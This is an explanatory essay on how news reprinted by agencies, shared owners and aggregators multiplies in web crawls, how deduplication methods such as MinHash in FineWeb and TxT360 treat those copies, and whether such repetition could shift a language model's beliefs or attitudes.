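# How Reprinted News Affects What Language Models Learn to Value

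## How one news story becomes many training documents

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it to do this on a training corpus, a collection of documents that for the largest models includes much of the public web. The corpus includes news articles, which, unlike most other writing, are routinely reprinted by other publishers. Newspapers buy finished articles from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner share articles, and websites republish what has appeared elsewhere. A single reporter's account of an event can therefore enter a corpus many times.

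Journalism scholars have studied this copying for decades, and computer scientists have more recently studied how repeated text affects a model. Neither group has settled whether a model trained on two hundred copies of one account and one copy of a rival account comes to favour the people, institutions or policies presented favourably in the repeated account. If it does, developers could count each event or each source once, though it isn't clear that this would be an improvement.

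### From the press office to the web page

In 2010 FebFast, an Australian charity that campaigns on the dangers of alcohol and drugs, issued a press release about going without alcohol for a month. The release claimed that many Australians would sooner do without friends, technology, sex and a car. In the survey it described, only one drinker in five would rather give up sex, while 12% would give up their friends and 12% their car.

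*The Silent Partner* (Johnston and Forde, 2011) traced what happened next. The release went to Australian Associated Press (AAP), the national news agency, or wire service, which gathers news and sells it as finished text to newspapers, broadcasters and websites. AAP changed "many Australians" in the opening to Australians in general, which the survey did not support. The websites of the Sydney Morning Herald, the Herald Sun and the Courier-Mail carried AAP's version and credited AAP. Sites in Russia, India, Britain, Vietnam and Serbia then ran the story without AAP's name, crediting themselves, their own national agencies or nobody. Britain's Daily Star gave the byline to an unnamed reporter of its own, made small changes to the phrasing and added only one new sentence, a comment from an Australian in London.

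Wire stories also get shorter before newspapers publish them. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) describes the editing process for American newspapers between 1920 and 1977. Wire staff edited stories from member papers, local bureaus could edit them again, and each newspaper could trim the result to fit its page. The newspapers wrote their own headlines, so headlines rarely match from copy to copy. Current practice looks similar. To imitate how a client paper handles wire copy, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) deleted the dateline (the place and date at the start) and the agency's credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30%.

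Credits are an unreliable guide to where a news story came from. A former online journalist at The Age in Melbourne told Johnston and Forde that adding a small fact to copy from Australian Associated Press (AAP) was enough to earn the byline. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) cites studies from Greece, the Netherlands and Australia in which papers subtly rewrote agency text and then named a staff journalist or no source. Some copies are labelled accurately. The trade magazine Editor and Publisher, for example, marks *AP's top editor discusses the future of news distribution* (2026) as a press release from the Associated Press (AP), the American agency. But a search for agency names will miss many copies, so anyone counting them has to compare the texts themselves.

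Agency copy spreads so easily partly because editors trust it. The same former journalist checked press releases before using them but did not check AAP copy. In 2009 the makers of an Australian satire programme exploited this trust by inventing a research institute and a survey on the gullibility of Australians. AAP reported the survey as real, and the story ran on newspaper websites around the country and on more than thirty radio stations. Two regional papers still had it online when Johnston and Forde wrote, well after the hoax had been exposed. The researchers picked these two cases because they were instructive, and the cases probably make the press office look more powerful than it usually is. A Dutch study, *Subsidizing the news?*, found that about one newspaper article in ten starts from a press release. It found no routine copy-pasting of releases at either the agency or the newspapers.

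Other copies come from shared ownership. When the trade publication Press Gazette (2022) sampled British news sites, nine of the Mirror's stories had also appeared on regional sites of its owner, Reach. Syndicates license columns to many papers at once. Aggregators, which collect articles from other sites, often make small edits before republishing them. The book chapter *The Global News Agencies* says agency text spreads widely partly because of aggregators, its ready-to-publish form, and the shortage of original foreign reporting. It adds that quotations in foreign news are very often the agency's own translations, so two papers that print the same quote may be repeating one translator's wording.

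News agencies also draw on each other's reports. The Slovenian Press Agency has few journalists abroad and relies on exchange agreements with foreign agencies. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) matched the agency's English articles with foreign reports in seven languages. They found that its writers mostly paraphrase and merge several sources, and write the opening afresh more often than the rest. The method matches sentences by meaning, so some matches may be two agencies describing the same event independently. But when a report was reused, it appears in another language with almost none of its original wording.

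### From the web page to the corpus

Web crawlers are programs that follow links and save the page at each address they reach. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, uses them to publish large snapshots of the web, and many corpora begin with one. One of these corpora, C4, is a filtered version of a single snapshot, and Silcock and colleagues estimate that it contains around 13 million news articles. Software strips out menus and advertising and keeps the running text.

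A crawler saves pages by address, so if the Herald Sun and the Courier-Mail each post the AAP story, the crawl holds two documents. Library databases can work differently. Boumans and colleagues note that in the United States, because of licensing terms, the LexisNexis archive lists an agency story once, however many newspapers print it. A crawler may also save a page before its publisher corrects it. Johnston and Forde describe a Dutch newspaper site that replaced an erroneous phrase in an agency story overnight, after a reader objected, and left no sign of the change. A crawler that visited on both days would have saved both versions.

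Developers can also obtain news under contract. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks which publishers license material to AI companies and which sue them. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI* (2026), the Associated Press describes itself as a supplier to media outlets and, increasingly, to technology companies. That agreement covers news for users of Apple's assistant, which need not involve training. Where a licence does cover training, an archive obtained directly from the agency might well contain one copy of a story that appears a hundred times in a crawl.

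### What training does with each copy

Pretraining is the main stage of a model's training. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The program processes many documents at once and combines their adjustments, but each document contributes to the combined adjustment.

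This procedure treats each document separately, regardless of whether two documents came from the same reporter or how many people read them. Events, sources and readers affect training only through the number of documents they generate. A wire story on two hundred small websites counts two hundred times even if nobody opened it, while an article that five million people read on one website counts once. The last copy of the wire story probably changes the model much less than the first, because training makes only small adjustments for text the model already predicts well.

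Developers commonly deduplicate web text, which means removing some of its repetition before training. Silcock and colleagues give the usual reasons: repeated text can make a model perform worse, it raises the risk that the model will reproduce private information, and copies of test questions in the corpus make the model's test scores hard to trust. None of these reasons concerns fair weight among sources, so a corpus could address them all and still contain forty differently worded accounts of one press conference.

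A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, using examples of good answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. This shapes its tone, what it refuses and how readily it offers opinions. Post-training could weaken, hide or strengthen a leaning that the model picked up from news. A chatbot's answers therefore reflect both stages, and auditors of the finished product can't easily tell which one produced a given slant.

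### Reprints, rewrites and independent reports

Suppose a news agency sends out this sentence: "Velden closed the Orre bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports, mayor Ines Falk said." (The town, the bridge and the mayor are invented.) A newspaper that removes the agency's name and prints the sentence unchanged has published a reprint. If the paper also cuts the end of the article, the result is still a reprint, but the two texts are now near-duplicates, which means their wording overlaps heavily but not completely.

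A second newspaper prints, "Cracks in two supports have shut Velden's Orre bridge, according to mayor Ines Falk." This is a rewrite, because it changes the wording but adds no information to the agency's story. A third newspaper sends a reporter to the bridge, who finds the inspector and a bus driver who says she warned the council in March about loose concrete. That article is an independent report, even though it covers the same closure and may contain some of the same phrases.

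Real articles often combine agency text with other sources. *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) compared British newspapers with copy from the Press Association, the national news agency, using a scheme designed by journalists. The scheme has three classes: articles derived wholly from agency copy, articles that combine it with other sources, and articles that use none of it. The Daily Star's version of the FebFast story, which adds one voice, is near the border of the middle class.

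Clough and colleagues also give an example of a rewrite that kept the facts but changed the tone. The agency wrote that a drink-driver "ran into" the Queen Mother's "official Daimler". In a tabloid's rewrite, a "DRUNK driver" had "ploughed into" her "limo". A hundred rewrites of one story may therefore all teach a model the same fact but different attitudes towards it, whereas a hundred reprints repeat both the fact and the tone.

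The distinction also matters for any remedy. Software that compares wording easily finds the first newspaper's article on the bridge but tends to miss the second. A rule that kept one article per event would catch the second but might also remove the third, the only one with new information. Metales and colleagues object to grouping news by event because it merges independent confirmations with copies.

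### Memorized text, beliefs, attitudes and values

A model that has met the Velden story many times might change in several ways, and researchers measure them with different tests.

A model might have memorized the text and be able to reproduce the news agency's sentence word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tests for this by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces exactly the next 50 tokens. A match is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks, because models can also produce real sentences that were never in their training data if those sentences are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points this out and uses comparable text from outside the training data to set a threshold. This caution is important for news, which is full of stock phrases.

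In this research, a belief is a measured preference for one factual answer over a competing one. A test might check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "cracks" than to "flooding" as the cause of the closure. Metales and colleagues trained a small model on claims about invented people, such as the city where someone called Ta Tasken was born, then checked whether its first choice for the end of the sentence matched the claim. For facts the model had already learned, they checked whether it now preferred a false answer to the true one.

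A model's attitude is how favourably its answers treat a person, institution, group or policy, for example whether they describe the Velden council as careful or negligent. Researchers can measure it by asking the model open questions and having people or another model rate the replies, or by asking whether it agrees with a set of statements. Wording can affect the result, so a sound test includes several versions of each question.

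A value is broader still. A model would have one if, for example, it consistently favored officials' claims over residents' in disputes about bridges, hospitals and taxes, however the question was worded, and advised people accordingly. A single favorable answer about one mayor would not show this, so a test for a value has to cover many subjects and include choices or recommendations as well as opinions.

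Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. A model can recite the mayor's statement and take no side on the council. It could also pick up a deferential tone from thousands of articles without being able to recite any of them.

### Four links

For reprinted news to shape a model's values, four things have to be true, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. News organisations copy news on a large scale, and the copying favours some sources over others. If every account were copied equally often, repetition would leave the balance between them roughly as it was.
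2. The copies survive data cleaning. Deduplication may remove most reprints and leave rewrites, in which case the wording loses its extra weight and the content keeps it.
3. Repetition changes what the model learns, beyond what it would have learned from a single copy.
4. The change reaches attitudes or values, and outlasts post-training. This is the link with the least direct evidence: no published experiment appears to vary the number of times a news story is reprinted and then measure a model's values.

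## How much news is copied, and from whom

Researchers in several countries have measured how much news is copied, and their main estimates range from under a fifth of articles to two-thirds of all text. They have looked less often at which sources benefit. These measurements describe what publishers put out, so they indicate what a corpus is likely to contain, but they can't show what a model trained on it memorizes, believes or favours.

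### Tracing stories by hand

In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University tried to establish where British news came from. They took every domestic story from two weeks of 2006 in the Guardian, Independent, Times, Telegraph and Daily Mail, and on the BBC and ITV evening news and two Radio 4 programmes. The sample contained 2,207 newspaper items and 402 broadcast items, mostly from serious outlets because the team expected to find the least copying there. For each item, they searched for agency copy, press releases and earlier reports on the same subject, then judged how much of the story came from that material.

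They concluded that 30% of the newspaper stories came entirely from agencies or other media, and another 19% came mainly from them. The Press Association was the largest supplier, and 47% of stories contained at least some of its copy. Readers had little way of knowing this, because the newspapers credited only 1% of stories to an agency and put a named journalist on 72%. For example, a front-page Telegraph story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium carried a reporter's byline, but most of its key facts and quotations had been in Press Association copy the day before. The rest had already appeared in the Sun and the Evening Standard.

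Public relations (PR) material, such as press releases and publicity events, was the main or only source for 19% of the newspaper stories. This overlaps with the agency figure because agencies also use press releases. Of the 259 stories in the sample that seemed to come wholly from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy, so press releases in Britain often reached the news through an agency, as FebFast's did through Australian Associated Press. When agencies, other media and PR are counted together, 60% of newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from ready-made material, and 12% showed no sign of it. For broadcast stories, the 60% figure fell to 34%, partly because broadcasters' longer items added interviews and discussion.

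Lewis and colleagues blame workload for the copying. The number of journalists at national newspapers changed little over twenty years, while the average number of editorial pages rose from 14.6 in 1985 to 41 in 2006.

The Cardiff method can mistake a shared source for copying. If two reporters take the same quotations from a press conference, a researcher comparing their articles might conclude that one copied the other. Lewis and colleagues think this was rare, because most journalists look at the agency's version of a story before writing their own. The PR figure is probably too low, since a publicist who telephones a reporter leaves no document to find. But tracing by hand also detects rewrites, which is a large advantage for studying what models learn. A story whose facts and quotations all come from the agency counts as dependent even if the reporter has reworded much of it.

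### Matching text by computer

Software can compare millions of articles, but most of it recognises only shared wording. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, used it on everything that 86 French news organisations published online in 2013, about 2.55 million documents. These included the dispatches of Agence France-Presse (AFP), the main French news agency. (Cagé joined AFP's board in 2015.)

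The researchers first grouped documents into events. Their program represented each document by the words that were frequent in it but rare elsewhere, grouped documents with similar profiles, and closed a group after a day without additions. They kept groups with more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 25,215 events. Within each event, they ordered the documents by publication time, searched each one for passages of at least 100 characters that also appeared in an earlier document, and counted the rest as original.

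By this measure, 32.6% of the text was original. About 22% of the documents were entirely original, and 17% had almost no original text. Outlets also copied quickly. In half of the events, a second outlet published within 22 minutes of the first, and in a quarter, within about four minutes. The quickest cases may not have involved an editor, because some sites posted AFP dispatches automatically. Outlets that took longer to cover an event wrote more of their own text.

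Much of this copying was licensed. On average, 61% of a document's text repeated something another organisation had published first, but the share fell to 16% when Cagé and colleagues excluded text from news agencies, which sell their copy for reprinting. Outlets were much less open about copying each other, and only 3.4% of documents, leaving agency copy aside, named the competitor whose text they had used.

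*Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) found less copying on leading American and British news sites. It searched about 162,000 articles from one month of 2017 for runs of seven words that also appeared in the output of four news agencies, in press releases from the distributor PR Newswire, or in other articles in the sample. About 70% of the text was original and 27% came from the agencies. Only 1.1% was unexplained overlap between outlets. Unlike the newspapers in the Cardiff sample, the sites usually credited agency text when they used a lot of it. Mail Online and the Washington Post published large numbers of agency stories unchanged.

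Press releases supplied 0.05% of the text, which seems to contradict Lewis and colleagues' finding that 19% of stories came from PR. Nicholls trusts this result less than the agency result. PR Newswire distributes only some press releases, and PR firms increasingly email their text to individual journalists. The program also looks for matching runs of seven words, and few remain after a reporter rewrites a release. The low figure is therefore decent evidence that these outlets seldom reprinted PR Newswire releases, but weak evidence about how much PR shaped their coverage.

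Smaller media markets seem to depend more on agencies. Nicholls cites Boumans and colleagues, who found that 48% of the Dutch articles in their sample came mostly from the national agency, and that online news relied on it more than print did. Nicholls also cites a Greek sample in which 56% of articles were at least 40% unoriginal text.

### Copies in a web crawl

The measurement whose data most resembles a training corpus uses CC-News, Common Crawl's collection of news pages. Metales and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published from 2017 to 2019 by 6,877 outlets. They split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and compared the articles with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many sequences two documents share. They counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if the shared sequences made up roughly 60% or more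 of all the distinct sequences in the pair. By this measure, 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample, had a near-copy at another outlet. Changing the threshold to 50% or 70% changed that share by only about one percentage point, and comparing more of each article's text also made little difference.

The program joined linked articles into copy chains, groups in which every article is a near-copy of at least one other. It found 12,243 chains, most of them short:

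| Outlets in the chain | Number of chains |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7,550 |
| 3–5 | 3,858 |
| 6–10 | 670 |
| 11–50 | 165 |

Keeping one article from each chain would remove about 25,500 articles, or 13% of the sample.

Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs to find out what the copies were. Of these, 52 were agency stories and 40 were stories shared between titles with the same owner. Another 22 were syndicated material from outside the agencies, such as columns and public-radio reports. In 8, both articles reproduced the same press release, and 1 came from an aggregator. A search for agency stories alone would have missed more than half of the real copying.

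The remaining 27 pairs were false matches, which the program had linked because both pages contained the same login prompt, paywall notice or report template. When the researchers deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, 116 of the 119 pairs the program still linked were real copies, and the share of copied articles in the whole sample stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, which is a reason for some caution. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed every time on whether one article depended on the other or on a common source.

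The true rate of copying in CC-News must be higher than 18.9%, because the 200,000 articles sampled are only about 28% of the collection. If a story ran at exactly two outlets and one of the articles is in the sample, there is only a 28% chance that the other is too. If it isn't, the first looks original. For a story that ran at five outlets, the chance of finding at least one match rises to about 73%. Long chains are easier to detect, but they appear shorter than they are. A chain of 50 outlets in the sample could well be part of one with more than 150 in the full collection.

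The program also misses copies that differ too much from the original. In a test on 200 articles, it linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their source but none of the language models' rewrites, which require a different kind of detector. It can also miss copies that were heavily cut. Silcock and colleagues had annotators match American newspaper articles by hand, and found that two copies of the same agency story shared on average only 23% of their five-word sequences, far below the 60% threshold. Scanning errors in the old newspapers explain part of this low overlap, so the figure for web pages is probably higher.

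### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Each study counted something different, so together they don't show that French journalists copy most or that copying has declined since 2006.

| Study | Material | What counts as copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Domestic stories in five British newspapers, 2006 | Content that a researcher traces wholly or mainly to agencies or other media | 49% of stories |
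| Cagé and colleagues | French online news about larger events, 2013 | Passages of 100 characters or more that an earlier document contains | 67% of text |
| Nicholls | Leading American and British sites, 2017 | Seven-word runs that match agency text | 27% of text |
| Metales and colleagues | Random sample of CC-News, 2017–2019 | An opening that largely matches an article at another outlet | 19% of articles |

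The French figure of 67% is so high mainly because it leaves out documents that did not belong to a large enough event. These made up two-thirds of all documents and 60% of the text, and many were local stories that no other outlet covered. If all of the excluded text was original, copied text made up about 27% of French online news. That is a minimum, because some of the excluded documents must have been copies too. Both figures also include text that outlets repeated from their own earlier versions of a story.

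The definition of a copy matters just as much. In the invented Velden example, the second newspaper reported the bridge's closure in its own words and added nothing. Lewis and colleagues would have counted its article as copied, but the other three studies would have counted it as original. An article that reprints eight agency paragraphs and adds four new ones would be mainly copied by the Cardiff standard and two-thirds copied by the French one. In CC-News, whether it counted as a copy would depend on whether the new paragraphs came at the top.

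The CC-News figure is the most relevant for a developer who wants to know how many reprints a crawl contains, but it is a minimum. The Cardiff figure is a better guide to how many articles depend on somebody else's reporting. The gap between the two figures suggests that much of this dependent news is reworded, although the studies differ in country, period, type of outlet and method.

### Whose accounts get copied

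Lewis and colleagues recorded who had issued the PR material that they found in the news:

| Origin of PR material | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 38% | 32% |
| Government | 21% | 39% |
| Public bodies, such as police, hospitals and universities | 23% | 14% |
| Charities and other non-governmental organisations | 11% | 8% |
| Professional associations | 5% | 4% |
| Citizens | 2% | 3% |

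Businesses supplied more than three times as much material as charities and campaign groups. A company's press release often provided the story itself, whereas journalists more often quoted charities for context or an opposing view. Trade unionists appeared as sources in only 1.5% of stories.

PR influenced health coverage more than any other subject, with 37% of health stories based wholly or mainly on it. The Daily Mail's article on a new hay fever vaccine reproduced a press release from the drug company Cytos and added no original material. Drug companies have an incentive to describe their own products favorably, so reprints of their releases are a much more promising place to look for an effect on a model's attitudes than reprints of a release about a road closure.

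Lewis and colleagues conclude from these figures that business is better at getting its material into the news. The figures may only reflect that business issues more material, since nobody counted the releases that journalists ignored. The distinction hardly matters for a training corpus, because the text is there either way. A more serious gap is that the researchers did not count how many outlets ran each release, so their results show whose material starts more stories, but not whether a story that starts with a company is reprinted more than one that starts with a charity.

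Not every article that uses an organisation's material takes its side. In 2006 the British education department published dry guidelines on school nurses, and the Daily Mail turned them into a hostile front-page story under the headline "A birth-control nurse for all schools". The low level of PR found in political coverage may also be an underestimate, since political publicists often work through private conversations that leave no text to trace.

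The French data come closer to measuring which accounts are copied most. Cagé and colleagues classified news events by the source of the information. For 84.5% of events, the information was already in the public domain, usually because a government, the police, a company or another organisation had announced it, or because it concerned a cultural or sporting event. Only 7% of events began with an outlet's own reporting, and 1.3% with an investigation. Articles about the public-domain events contained less original text than the others. The researchers point out that some of the copied text may have come straight from a press release rather than from the first outlet to publish it, but it is still repeated in the corpus. On this evidence, copying favours news that somebody chose to announce.

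Copying also favours established outlets. Other media heavily copied national dailies such as Le Monde and Le Parisien, but almost never copied Le Monde diplomatique, which has an alter-globalisation outlook, or the Christian weekly Témoignage chrétien. These two papers also write nearly all their own text, so a crawl of French news would contain each of their views about once. Rivals often credited the investigative site Mediapart for its scoops but did not copy much of its wording, perhaps because its articles are long and have to be condensed. A corpus would therefore contain its findings mostly as rewrites, in whatever tone each rival preferred.

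Unequal copying is much older than the web. Silcock and colleagues report that agency and syndicated material once made up over half the content of American local newspapers. Their annotators read the approximately 19,000 front-page articles from four days between 1930 and 1974. Roughly 9,000 were copies of 1,683 stories.

In *Newswire*, the same group (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) later used scanned front pages to identify 2.7 million agency articles from 1878 to 1977. Newspapers had printed these articles about 32 million times, or 12 times each on average. Washington was the stated place of writing for 27% of the articles, followed by New York and London at 5% each. The articles covered Europe more than other foreign regions, except during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Women accounted for 4.6% of mentions of people whom the software could identify.

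President Dwight Eisenhower was the person mentioned most, appearing in 9,530 articles. Newspapers reprinted these 33.7 times on average, nearly three times the rate for all agency articles. Eisenhower was in office in the 1950s, when the collection contains the most articles, so any agency story from those years had more chances to be reprinted. Editors may also have been especially keen on stories about the president. Comparing articles sent out in the same week would be a fair test of this, and the dataset makes it possible because it lists the newspapers that ran each article. The researchers compiled the dataset partly for training language models, and for that purpose they included each article only once.

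### Central ownership and slant

Same-owner sharing was the second most common kind of copying in the CC-News sample. An owner that supplies a hundred of its own outlets has less commercial reason to avoid offending any political side than a news agency, which sells to newspapers of every political colour.

American local television provides the best evidence on whether such owners change the news. In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024) studied the three largest owners, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, which control 40% of the stations that produce local news. They followed 216 changes of ownership, using transcripts from more than 600 stations to compare those that changed hands with those that did not, including others in the same local market.

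Mentions of local places and local politicians fell by around 10% after Sinclair bought a station and rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought one. Gray's purchases had no detectable effect. The three companies are similar in size and structure, so central ownership does not by itself make coverage less local. It lets one company change coverage at many outlets at once, and whether and how coverage changes depends on the company.

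Sinclair is also the owner with the clearest political slant. It produces "must-run" segments centrally and requires all its stations to air them in their news. Martin and colleagues review earlier research which found that stations shifted from local to national politics after Sinclair bought them, and presented national politics in more conservative terms. Other work in their review links Sinclair's programming to viewers' attitudes towards national politics and to presidential vote shares. Those are effects on people, and a model may respond to repetition differently.

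Martin and colleagues found no measurable loss of viewers after Sinclair took over a station, even though the station's coverage had changed. They analysed broadcasts rather than web pages, so the results don't show how much of Sinclair's material a web crawler would collect. But Sinclair owns roughly a hundred stations affiliated with the main national networks. If each posted the same segment on its website, a crawler could collect about a hundred copies of a commentary written in one office.

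### The defence of wire copy, and what readers choose

Nicholls argues that a newspaper that prints and credits agency copy is using it as intended, to cover more of the world than its own staff could reach. About half of the text that the four agencies sent out during the month of that study appeared on at least one of the news sites. Without the agency, a small paper would rarely have sent its own reporter to Washington or Seoul, and would more likely have carried no report. This weakens the idea that reprints crowd out independent reports.

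The defence works better for newspaper readers than for language models. Someone who reads an agency story in the local paper sees it once, or perhaps again on another site. In a 2013 survey that Cagé and colleagues analysed, French people who followed the news online used an average of 2.35 outlets in a week. The average event in their collection produced 34 documents from 15 outlets, and a model trained on the whole collection would process all 34.

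Cagé and colleagues compared articles about the same event, allowing for differences between outlets and dates. An article with 50 percentage points more original text received about 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more on Twitter. They then combined share counts with each site's daily traffic to estimate how often people viewed each article. Original text made up about a third of the content but an estimated 45% to 61% of what people read, which means readers saw a given line of original text between 1.7 and 3.3 times as often as a line of copied text.

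The range is wide because the researchers did not have page views for every article. They inferred views from social media shares, using five months of data from Le Monde to work out how the two relate. Only 16% of French online news readers shared stories, and they were younger than the rest. Even by the lowest estimate, original reporting made up a larger proportion of what people read than of what outlets published, which is all that a crawl reflects.

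## What data cleaning removes and what it leaves

Before training, developers filter out spam, badly formatted pages and text in the wrong language, and they usually deduplicate the rest. The number of reprints left in the training data therefore depends on deduplication programs designed mostly to catch advertisements, website templates and pages that a crawler saved many times. Research on these programs covers what stays in a corpus and how well the resulting models score on tests, but there is almost no evidence on how the programs affect the models' beliefs or preferences.

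### How MinHash finds copies

A corpus of ten billion documents contains about fifty billion billion pairs, too many to compare directly. MinHash makes the comparison manageable by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. The settings below come from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

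The program first splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences. Suppose the agency's story on the Velden bridge reads, "Velden closed the Orre bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two supports, mayor Ines Falk said. Repairs will take six weeks." These 23 words give 19 sequences, beginning with "Velden closed the Orre bridge" and "closed the Orre bridge on". If a newspaper cuts the last sentence, the remaining 18 words give 14 sequences, all of which also appear in the agency's version.

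The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. Here it is 14/19, or 74%. If the newspaper also changes "Monday" to "yesterday", it alters the five sequences that contain the word, and the similarity falls to 9/24, or 38%. The same change in a 400-word article would leave the similarity at 98%. The rewrite that begins "Cracks in two supports have shut Velden's Orre bridge" shares no five-word sequence with the agency's text, so its similarity is zero.

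The program estimates this figure quickly using hash functions, which are rules that convert any string of words into a number. The numbers look random, but the same words always give the same number. The program applies one hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest number. If two documents have a similarity of 74%, the chance that their smallest numbers match is also 74%, because every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the numbers match only if both documents contain that sequence. FineWeb's program repeats this with 112 hash functions, giving each document a signature of 112 numbers.

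It then divides each signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. For documents with similarity *s*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴:

| Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

Finally, the program joins matching documents into clusters, the same way Metales and colleagues built their copy chains from CC-News. It keeps one random document from each cluster and deletes the rest. The remaining copy of a wire story might be the agency's full text or a shortened version without the agency's name.

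Deduplication can miss copies whose endings were cut. A 400-word agency story that loses its last 30% has a similarity of about 70% with the original, so the chance of a direct match is only slightly better than even. The shortened copy may still join the cluster through another copy of intermediate length. Partial overlap also survived in the corpus of pre-1918 Polish texts described in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). MinHash removed only 418 of its 298,102 documents. The developers then sampled 2,944 of the remaining documents for testing and found that about 6% were at least half contained in the training text.

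Developers who work with news sometimes change how they detect duplicates. For a set of English articles from Common Crawl's news collection, *ContinuousBench* (2026) divides the number of sequences two articles share by the number in the shorter article, a measure called containment. The Velden story without its last sentence would score 100% against the original. For a Swedish news corpus, *Reading the News* (2026) lowers the similarity threshold to 25% to find more candidates, then checks each pair by counting the character edits needed to turn one article into the other. Both changes help catch edited reprints but not thorough rewrites.

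### What earlier corpora missed

Older corpora used cruder checks. RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles from Common Crawl, excluded any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another. C4 removed repeated paragraphs. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied MinHash to both in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* and found that 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews still had a near-duplicate in the same training set.

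The news corpus had the higher rate even though its developers had already tried to remove copies. Lee and colleagues observed that many near-duplicates in news data were the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. In another news dataset, two texts were identical except that one began "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other began "(AP) - New York officials say". A check that compares only the opening characters would miss this duplicate, and such edits are routine for agency stories. In C4, by contrast, much of the near-duplicate text was computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates.

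These rates also underestimate reprinting. After MinHash flagged a pair, Lee and colleagues accepted it only if the two texts were more than 80% alike token by token, which excludes most pairs in which one article was cut substantially. When they instead searched for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, they found that these made up 19.4% of the text in RealNews and 7.18% in C4.

Lee and colleagues argued for thorough deduplication, mainly because models trained on the cleaned text reproduced much less of it word for word and predicted new text just as well. Many developers followed this advice, but they have since disagreed, mainly about whether to keep one copy of each text in the whole corpus or more than one.

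### Why FineWeb keeps one copy per snapshot

Common Crawl's snapshots overlap because its crawler returns to pages it has saved before. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all 96 snapshots. They worked backwards from the newest, so they dropped an old page if any later snapshot contained a match. This reduced the dataset from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots.

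The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from each version of the corpus and compared their scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Removing copies globally hardly improved the scores. To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot, one on the text that global deduplication had kept and the other on the text it had removed, which they first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

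A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. Most good pages from 2013 had a copy in some later snapshot, so deduplication removed them from the old one, while many junk pages appeared only once and stayed in the data. Penedo and colleagues switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and raised the scores to the level of RefinedWeb, a strong public corpus. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing documents from clusters of fewer than about a hundred can be harmful.

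This is weaker evidence for keeping copies than it first appears. Global deduplication left a newer copy of each good page from 2013 in the corpus, but it changed the proportions. A useful page that the crawler had saved forty times now counted once, the same as a page of keywords. Better filtering of the junk might have solved the same problem, as the researchers suggest.

Because of this choice, the number of copies of a news story in FineWeb depends more on how many snapshots contain it than on how many outlets ran it. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of articles from state media, has 79 million English articles from FineWeb. Keeping only the latest saved version from each web address leaves 21 million. The extra copies come from repeated visits to the same pages, not from reprints by other outlets, but training processes them in the same way. A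 publisher that keeps its articles online at fixed addresses for ten years therefore gets more weight than one that deletes them or puts them behind a paywall.

Anyone who builds on FineWeb inherits these copies. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) extracted FineWeb's pages about manufacturing and judged that many duplicates remained. It ran MinHash again, then a method that compares meaning, and together they removed about 80% of the documents.

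### Removing copies, then repeating the survivors

Other developers remove copies from the whole corpus and then restore some of the repetition, a procedure known as rehydration. In *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) combined 99 Common Crawl snapshots with 14 other sources, such as Wikipedia and court opinions, and deduplicated everything together, which left about 5 trillion tokens. They recorded how many copies each remaining document originally had, and their recipe for repeating documents expands the corpus to more than 15 trillion tokens.

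*K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters that a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained on TxT360 and other data. Its developers give the number of times they repeated web documents:

| Copies found | Repeats in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 3 |
| 6–100 | 5 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 |
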